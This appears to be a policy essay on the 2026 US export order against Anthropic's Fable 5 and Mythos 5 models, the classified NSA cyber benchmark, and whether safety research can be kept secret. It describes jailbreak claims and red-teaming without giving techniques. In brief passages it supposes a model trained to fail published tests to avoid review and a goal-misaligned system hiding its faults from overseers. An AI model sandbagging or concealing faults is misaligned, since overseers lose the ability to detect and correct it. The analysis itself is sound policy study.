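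Neither agency appears to have issued guidance or an exception for weapons evaluations by early October 2026. BIS has worked on other parts of AI policy. On 31 May 2026 it published guidance on licences for advanced computing equipment destined for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, or with parent companies there (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that the agency's regulatory plan for the year included formally repealing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had proposed controls on model weights.

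For now, a company unsure whether a particular transfer needs a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, though the opinion does not oblige the bureau to grant a licence later. The company can also apply early for multi-year authorisations, and meanwhile log and restrict who sees the results. A large developer with its own export lawyers can manage this, but a university group with only a few weeks of access to a model may find it easier to exclude its one foreign expert.

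## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before June 2026, export law affected AI safety work mostly through the contents of documents, such as a transcript that describes how to produce a toxin. That month, the US Commerce Department applied it to the use of a model, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, regardless of what they wanted to ask. The order lasted 18 days, and Americans lost access too.

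### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence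 to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg printed the text the next day, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

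On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

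| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers; no foreign employees of Anthropic without a licence | The same |
| 26–30 June | No change | Approved organisations and their foreign employees; Anthropic's foreign employees |
| From 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

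Because of the second letter, for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards.

### Two legal grounds and a new idea of export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's export bureau, BIS, tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

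Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed that the department had never used this power before.
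- A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The EAR section is a poor fit for a worldwide order because it concerns named countries, while the order also covered Danes and New Zealanders. In a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires. They wanted an answer by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published one.

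Both grounds also depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. When someone in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back text, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law, a change that would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

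The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had proposed controls only on weights.

The department could answer that access would gradually transfer the technology, because a rival laboratory can send a model vast numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

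A better argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the order's legal framework plausible at first sight, largely for this reason. But the order also barred foreigners from harmless uses, such as asking Fable 5 to translate a menu. Rozenshtein argues that the department could justify such a broad ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably filter out the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could.

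Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to decide the case.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order exempted citizens and permanent residents, as is usual under the EAR. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. An IP address can show roughly where someone is, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Brazilian student in Chicago. A business customer might have thousands of employees using the model, and Anthropic would have had to know which of them the order covered. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

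A longer deadline would have helped only if Anthropic had used it to start checking users' identity documents, and by its own account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The NeurIPS organisers had excluded Huawei because they thought sanctions law was broader than it was. Anthropic, by contrast, had to exclude people its order did not cover in order to comply with it.

The exemption for permanent residents also confused people in the industry. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Anthropic, had lost access to his own work. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that he holds a green card and was exempt, although its headline repeats the rumour.

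### What safety researchers lost

The order most clearly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered them wherever they worked. They regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and to Fable 5 after about 18 days. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

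It is hard to tell how much this happened. Anthropic built an improved safeguard during the suspension, so work on the problem did not stop. But the company does not appear to have disclosed how many employees lost access, which projects they had to leave, or whether the safeguard would have been finished sooner with them. Employees also had trouble finding out what was wrong. Management's explanation changed several times, according to New York Times reporting summarised in NDTV's *“What To Believe?” US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

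Outside testers lost access to both models regardless of nationality. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, expected the halt to cut short an early period for security experiments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Glasswing partners could no longer use Mythos 5 to find flaws in software before attackers did. The 26 June exemption helped the approved American organisations, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

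UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. As a foreign body, it would have needed a licence to keep using the model after 12 June. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic applied for one on its behalf, or whether any of the institute's tests stopped.

In September, Anthropic did not give the institute the newer Mythos 5.1 to test before release, though similar American organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. The June controls no longer applied by then, and no public evidence connects them to this decision. The EU's cybersecurity agency did begin testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but the agency did not have Mythos 5.1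 either.

There is even less evidence about academics. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline, but no academic safety project is known to have stopped because of the order. Few researchers could have come to depend on the model, because it had been public for only three days.

### The jailbreak as a scientific claim

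Researchers can test a jailbreak like any other experimental result, by repeating it, comparing the answers with those of other models and trying it on harder problems. Such tests would have been the natural way to resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

Amazon's researchers made the claim that led to the order. The White House adviser David Sacks vouched for the claim by calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning deserved attention, but its reputation could not establish how dangerous the finding was.

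On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and described the report's results as a few minor software flaws, all previously known. In a 30 June post, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then reported that several models less capable than Fable 5 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If this is right, Chinese intelligence could already get the results in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

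However, this comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If weaker models can solve the same easy problems, that does not show what Fable 5 would do with hard ones after someone bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but its post does not describe a test on harder targets, which would have addressed the government's concern more directly.

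Few outsiders could check either side's claims. Amazon would not discuss the details of its talks with the government. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, to review Amazon's report. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy to perform but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She is well qualified, but Anthropic chose her. Most other experts had not seen the report, and after 12 June they could not use the model either, so the order made it much harder for outsiders to test the claim it was based on.

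On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, separately announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful abilities. His team had obtained malicious answers within hours and, after two more days, sometimes several steps of malicious activity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether this influenced the order. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic's is more reassuring about what the British team had achieved.

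Anthropic later began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for what it adds, but it might score high for ease of use if Moussouris is right. A scale like this would at least have let the two sides identify which part of the finding they disagreed about.

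Governments had examined the safeguards before the launch and before the withdrawal. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block risky requests. It reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

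CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so outsiders have only the company's summary. If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department had to shut the model down.

### The security case and its critics

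The government had a stronger argument about the underlying model than about the particular jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 gave the public access to the same model with safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass those safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. One official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

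Officials also described the order as a last resort, saying they had spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Semafor reported that some government officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

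More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 150. They argued that he had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Other critics suspected a vendetta, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection.

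The most important objection for safety research came from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon's warning led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, so a company that finds a weakness in its own model may now hesitate to tell officials, even if they could help fix it.

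A brief suspension of Fable 5 might have been defensible while experts tested how far the jailbreak went. A rule based on nationality is much harder to defend. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal could, and a Canadian safety engineer whom Anthropic has employed for years is probably a smaller risk than an anonymous customer in Texas. The department presumably used export law because it was available. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government testing of new models voluntary, so it gave officials no power to stop a release.

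### Vetting individuals

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose checking individuals according to risk instead of excluding foreigners as a group. They want the government to publish a clear framework for deciding which foreign employees may have sensitive access. Both worked on the earlier analysis of export controls and biological evaluations.

The proposal matters most for employees who handle unreleased models, weights, source code or dangerous-capability evaluations. The government had already considered both approaches. Officials had floated a ban on foreign employees using frontier models at US laboratories, but industry objections kept it out of the June executive order, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), which reproduces part of the article. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic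 letter, instead listed help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies could work with AI companies.

Vetting would come closer to universalism than the June order did. Suppose an Indian researcher at Anthropic tests safeguards against cyberattacks. A vetting officer could look at her employment history, her finances and any ties to a foreign military, and might clear her to see test results but not the weights. Under the June order, she would have lost access to the whole model whatever her record.

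Defenders of nationality rules could point out that some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening their families. A vetting officer could consider this real risk without assuming that it applies equally to everyone from the same country. Vetting can fail, as it did when British security officers cleared Klaus Fuchs for atomic work while he was spying for the Soviet Union. It is also slow, so a company would need to start before an emergency. If officers routinely refused applicants from certain countries without giving reasons, vetting would in effect become a nationality rule. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this easier to detect.

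Vetting would do little for ordinary users, since nobody could investigate hundreds of millions of them, but it could help outside evaluators such as the staff of UK AISI. If the government cleared these evaluators in advance, an order like the one in June could exempt them from the start. A University of Surrey paper goes further and recommends that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

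### What officials and lawyers have said since

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Khawam and Schnabel noted in July that the settlement covered only two models, so any laboratory could face a similar order over its next model. The title of *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), published that month by another law firm, Spencer Fane, suggests much the same view.

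Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers would know in advance when a model might need a licence. Publication would also let outside experts dispute a threshold before anyone lost access. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also wants Congress or regulators to write such rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

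Some officials want to use export controls more widely. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called them an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Officials in June had defended the order as a reluctant response to a particular danger, but Michael described controls as a way to make companies cooperate. Neither of the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter concerns a company's willingness to cooperate, so an order issued to make companies cooperate would be easier to challenge in court.

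Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent, but those limits failed to keep the knowledge inside the United States. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on software and data have generally been far less effective than controls on physical goods. A model that runs only on a company's own servers is easier to control, because the company can switch it off everywhere in an evening. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot AI has done with its Kimi models, the US government cannot recall them.

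## Secret benchmarks and the dispute over classified safety research

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders could not see most of the evidence in the dispute over Fable 5 because Anthropic, Amazon and a few officials kept it to themselves, whereas the government keeps the evidence from the classified test secret by design.

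### How the classified benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three bodies 60 days to develop one for cyberattacks: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The process has five steps:

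1. The agencies develop the tests and set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can approach the government while a model is still under development to find out whether it will qualify.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
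5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), argued that the President could not have gone further without Congress. The law firm McDermott, in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), still sees a risk that the voluntary practice will become a standard of care. A company that skipped the review might then look negligent in court.

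A draft of the order gave the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the signed order, the period is 30 days and comes before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. Some news reports instead describe it as a review before public release.

The order does not specify whether developers must hand over a model's weights or only let officials query it. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons or behaves as its developer intends. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nothing requires them to publish results or even name the models covered.

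Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. Several of its provisions also affect safety research:

- Agencies must give priority to research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what other researchers call alignment.
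- The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials must form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-teaming and security research that companies cannot do alone.
- The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials review the methods before publication, "where appropriate".
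- A classified annex deals with sensitive national security issues.

The testing methods were due by 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce that they have met this deadline, and they could meet it without publishing anything.

### What has happened since August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which excludes allied governments and researchers. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's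 *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that "covered frontier model" still had no public definition and "trusted partner" had no established criteria.

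The government also seems to have stopped CAISI from publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop in June, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, adds that testing continues but the results stay inside the government. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, they would explain why the public has only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

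Critics who rarely agree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. They include the AI Now Institute, which usually wants stricter rules for the industry, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which usually wants fewer and criticized the framework as "hidden, black-boxed". The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the work.

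### A published test and a secret one

In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. A reader of that evaluation can check at least three things:

- **Task design.** A reader can ask whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Breaking into a simulated network that nobody is defending is much easier than breaking into a bank.
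- **Number of attempts.** Five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 80 percent. Fifty in a hundred narrow the range to about 40 to 60 percent.
- **Success rate.** A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is still dangerous if attempts are cheap, but it is a different danger from a model that nearly always succeeds.

Readers still have to trust the institute on many points. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most outside experts could not repeat the tests. But an expert in Brazil could point out that a task was too easy, and the institute would have to answer the criticism on its merits.

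A secret result allows none of this. If the NSA designated a model and someone leaked the designation, outsiders would know that the model had crossed a threshold, but not what the threshold was, how often the model had crossed it or on what kind of task. The agency's reviewers may judge the evidence as impersonally as UK AISI's do, but they need clearances, which excludes nearly all foreigners.

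There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Publishing a task built around a real, unpatched software flaw would reveal the flaw to every reader. A detailed breakdown of results could help criminals choose which model to use for each stage of an attack. The choice of tasks might also reveal what the NSA can do. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

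Published tasks also lose their value as tests once they get into a model's training data, because the model may repeat remembered solutions. In 2023 OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. If a government reviewed models that scored above a threshold, a developer might train a model to fail the published tasks to avoid review.

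These reasons justify hiding the tasks and some of the detailed results, but not how the process works. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants the government to publish the categories of ability that trigger a review, yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and for how long, and a prompt notice whenever it restricts one, none of which would help anyone break into a computer.

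The comparison with encryption works less well for the threshold itself. A developer can count the bits in a key, but has to run a test to find out whether a model can take over a company's network. Earlier American proposals based the threshold on the amount of computing used in training, typically 10²⁶ operations, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy accepts this only as a first screen, since a little additional training can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A public screen combined with secret tests would at least let most developers know they were not affected.

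### The case for secrecy in safety research

Governments might want to restrict research that reduces danger, as well as research that measures it, like the NSA's benchmark, because safety findings can also be useful to people who would misuse them.

A paper on a monitoring system may show which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses, and so help an attacker evade it. A paper can also reveal abilities its authors did not mean to disclose. If a company reports a new way to supervise an AI agent that works alone for weeks, its rivals learn that such an agent exists.

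Safety methods may also speed up a rival's deployment. For example, a rival army might hold back an AI system for planning operations because the system sometimes ignores orders. If American researchers published a way to fix this, the army could put the system into service, and the system would be a greater threat to the United States because it was safer for the army to use.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a case in which secrecy about a basic finding may have mattered a great deal. In 1940, physicists outside Germany withheld a report showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The withheld report could have corrected their error, though historians disagree about how much the error held back the German project.

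The Allies wanted the German reactor to fail. The American government may likewise want a rival's AI to be weak, but it has no reason to want it to be uncontrollable. If a Chinese laboratory misjudges whether its model can escape supervision, the consequences may spread beyond China. The United States could therefore harm itself by keeping secret the information that would correct such an error.

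### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the broadest case against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects the first company that builds one to hide it for months, because it fears competitors and a public backlash, and to use it to build even better systems.

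In that case, he argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo thinks this would probably end with a dangerous system that its overseers believed to be safe. People notice and fix most faults, but a capable system with the wrong goals may try to stop them from noticing, and a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic. Even if the system were safe, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

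He used to think openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race between developers. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn through spying what the American public does not know. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Under his proposal, companies would keep the weights secret but announce what their best internal models can do. They would publish a safety case, the argument and evidence that a model is acceptably safe, and let their employees criticise it in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models.

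Sandia's missed error and the inflated claims for the X-ray laser support his worry about small groups of reviewers. Weapons designers could settle many disputes with a nuclear test, but no comparable experiment can show that an AI system will stay under control once it has more power than it had during testing.

Kokotajlo's claim about spying is less convincing. A rival may learn that a system exists without learning exactly how its safeguards fail, and criminals and smaller states cannot spy as well as China can. Ten thousand researchers would also be hard to monitor, and some might use their access to copy the model's abilities or sell a jailbreak. But a few hundred researchers chosen for competence would be much better than a few dozen insiders. Choosing them by nationality would shrink the pool again for a reason that has little to do with finding errors.

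### Publishing alignment methods but not capabilities

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a simpler division. Governments would keep secret what makes their systems powerful but publish the code, training procedures and tests that keep those systems under control. The essay argues that a country would lose no strategic advantage by doing this, because alignment methods "don't help you train bigger models", and that every country would be safer if its rivals were less likely to lose control of their systems.

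The difficulty is that many methods serve both ends. The essay itself concedes this for training on human judgements, the 2017 safety method that later made chatbots commercially useful. It proposes removing the details that increase capability where possible, and otherwise accepting a small cost. It also lists four kinds of work that it thinks mostly help safety, but each of them can help a rival or an attacker too:

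| Type of work | How it helps safety | How it could help a rival or attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | Reveal what a model computes internally | Suggest better designs for new models |
| Evaluation benchmarks | Measure dangerous abilities | Supply ready-made training exercises |
| Monitoring systems | Catch misbehaviour | Show what the monitor overlooks |
| Red-teaming results | Expose weak safeguards | Explain how to get past them |

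Interpretability research has already helped with AI capabilities. In 2022, a Stanford-led team designed an alternative to the usual language model architecture and tested candidate designs partly on a task taken from Anthropic's interpretability research. The benefit was modest and would hardly have justified keeping the interpretability research secret.

Benchmarks are a bigger problem, especially in cybersecurity. Developers now improve models by setting them tasks, marking the results automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. If a good set of automatically marked hacking tasks were published, a rival could use it to improve its models' hacking ability as well as to measure it.

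The essay's division therefore doesn't work as a rule for whole fields of research, and its claim that publication has no downside is wrong. A method is still worth publishing if it reduces the chance of a disaster abroad by enough to justify the help it gives a competitor. General methods for detecting deception or supervising agents will often meet that standard, but a working jailbreak for a model in public use usually won't, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw.

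The essay suggests that an independent authority similar to NIST make these judgements. At present, they would fall largely to the agencies that must research steerability and control under NSPM-11. The memorandum does not require them to publish any of that work, even if it would make everyone's systems safer.

### Could the government classify private research?

Ordinary classification rules do not apply to most AI research at universities and companies. Mark and Scher examine what would happen if the government tried to classify this research under a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. They think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old statutes.

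The law would then have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat academic AI research as protected speech, and probably company research too, though perhaps with weaker protection. A rule against publishing it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume is unconstitutional.

Classifying a document is not enough to stop a publisher. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government had to ask the courts to block publication. The Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher draw a test from the case: courts may block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined, so it is influential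 but not the Court's formal holding.

The government has met a standard like this once, in the *Progressive* case, where everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction, and they doubted that speculative risks, even of human extinction, would meet the standard. The evidence on cyberattacks has since become stronger. In April 2026, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. A judge might now accept that publishing a particular attack method would cause immediate harm, but the government would still find it very hard to suppress a general paper on alignment.

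The NSA's benchmark could become evidence in such a case. The government might argue that a paper explains how to give a model abilities above the classified threshold. The researcher could not dispute this without seeing the tests, and showing them to the defence would risk disclosing them. Mark and Scher report that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks for the same reason.

Restrictions on working with particular foreigners may be easier to defend. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in resolving conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the decision to defend licensing of dangerous models. The decision seems at least as relevant to a ban on helping a listed foreign laboratory, although the Court stressed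 that Americans remained free to speak independently.

The government can also avoid much of the constitutional problem by having researchers agree to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. Under the executive order, the government's access to covered models is subject to nondisclosure requirements. If an outside expert signs an agreement to see the benchmark, the government can enforce it without proving that publication would cause a disaster. For safety researchers, such agreements are probably a more realistic limit on publication than a new born-secret law.

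### Are model weights speech?

Courts have given source code some protection because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Programmers don't use a model's weights this way, since the weights are billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. They rely partly on the appeals court opinion in Bernstein's encryption case, which is weak support because it was withdrawn.

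A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection the First Amendment offers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from any human, but accepts that some laws on AI systems and weights could still be unconstitutional.

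After the export order on Anthropic's models, the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. He asked who outside the laboratories could bring a case. A researcher who had lost access to a model might be able to, particularly since the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive speech. That right has covered foreign propaganda, so it should also cover an American who wants to read a safety paper from Beijing.

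The legal status of model weights affects how well others can check safety research. In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Another team can investigate the result much more thoroughly if it has the altered weights. If papers are protected speech and weights are not, the government could let researchers publish their conclusion but stop them from releasing the model that others need to test it.

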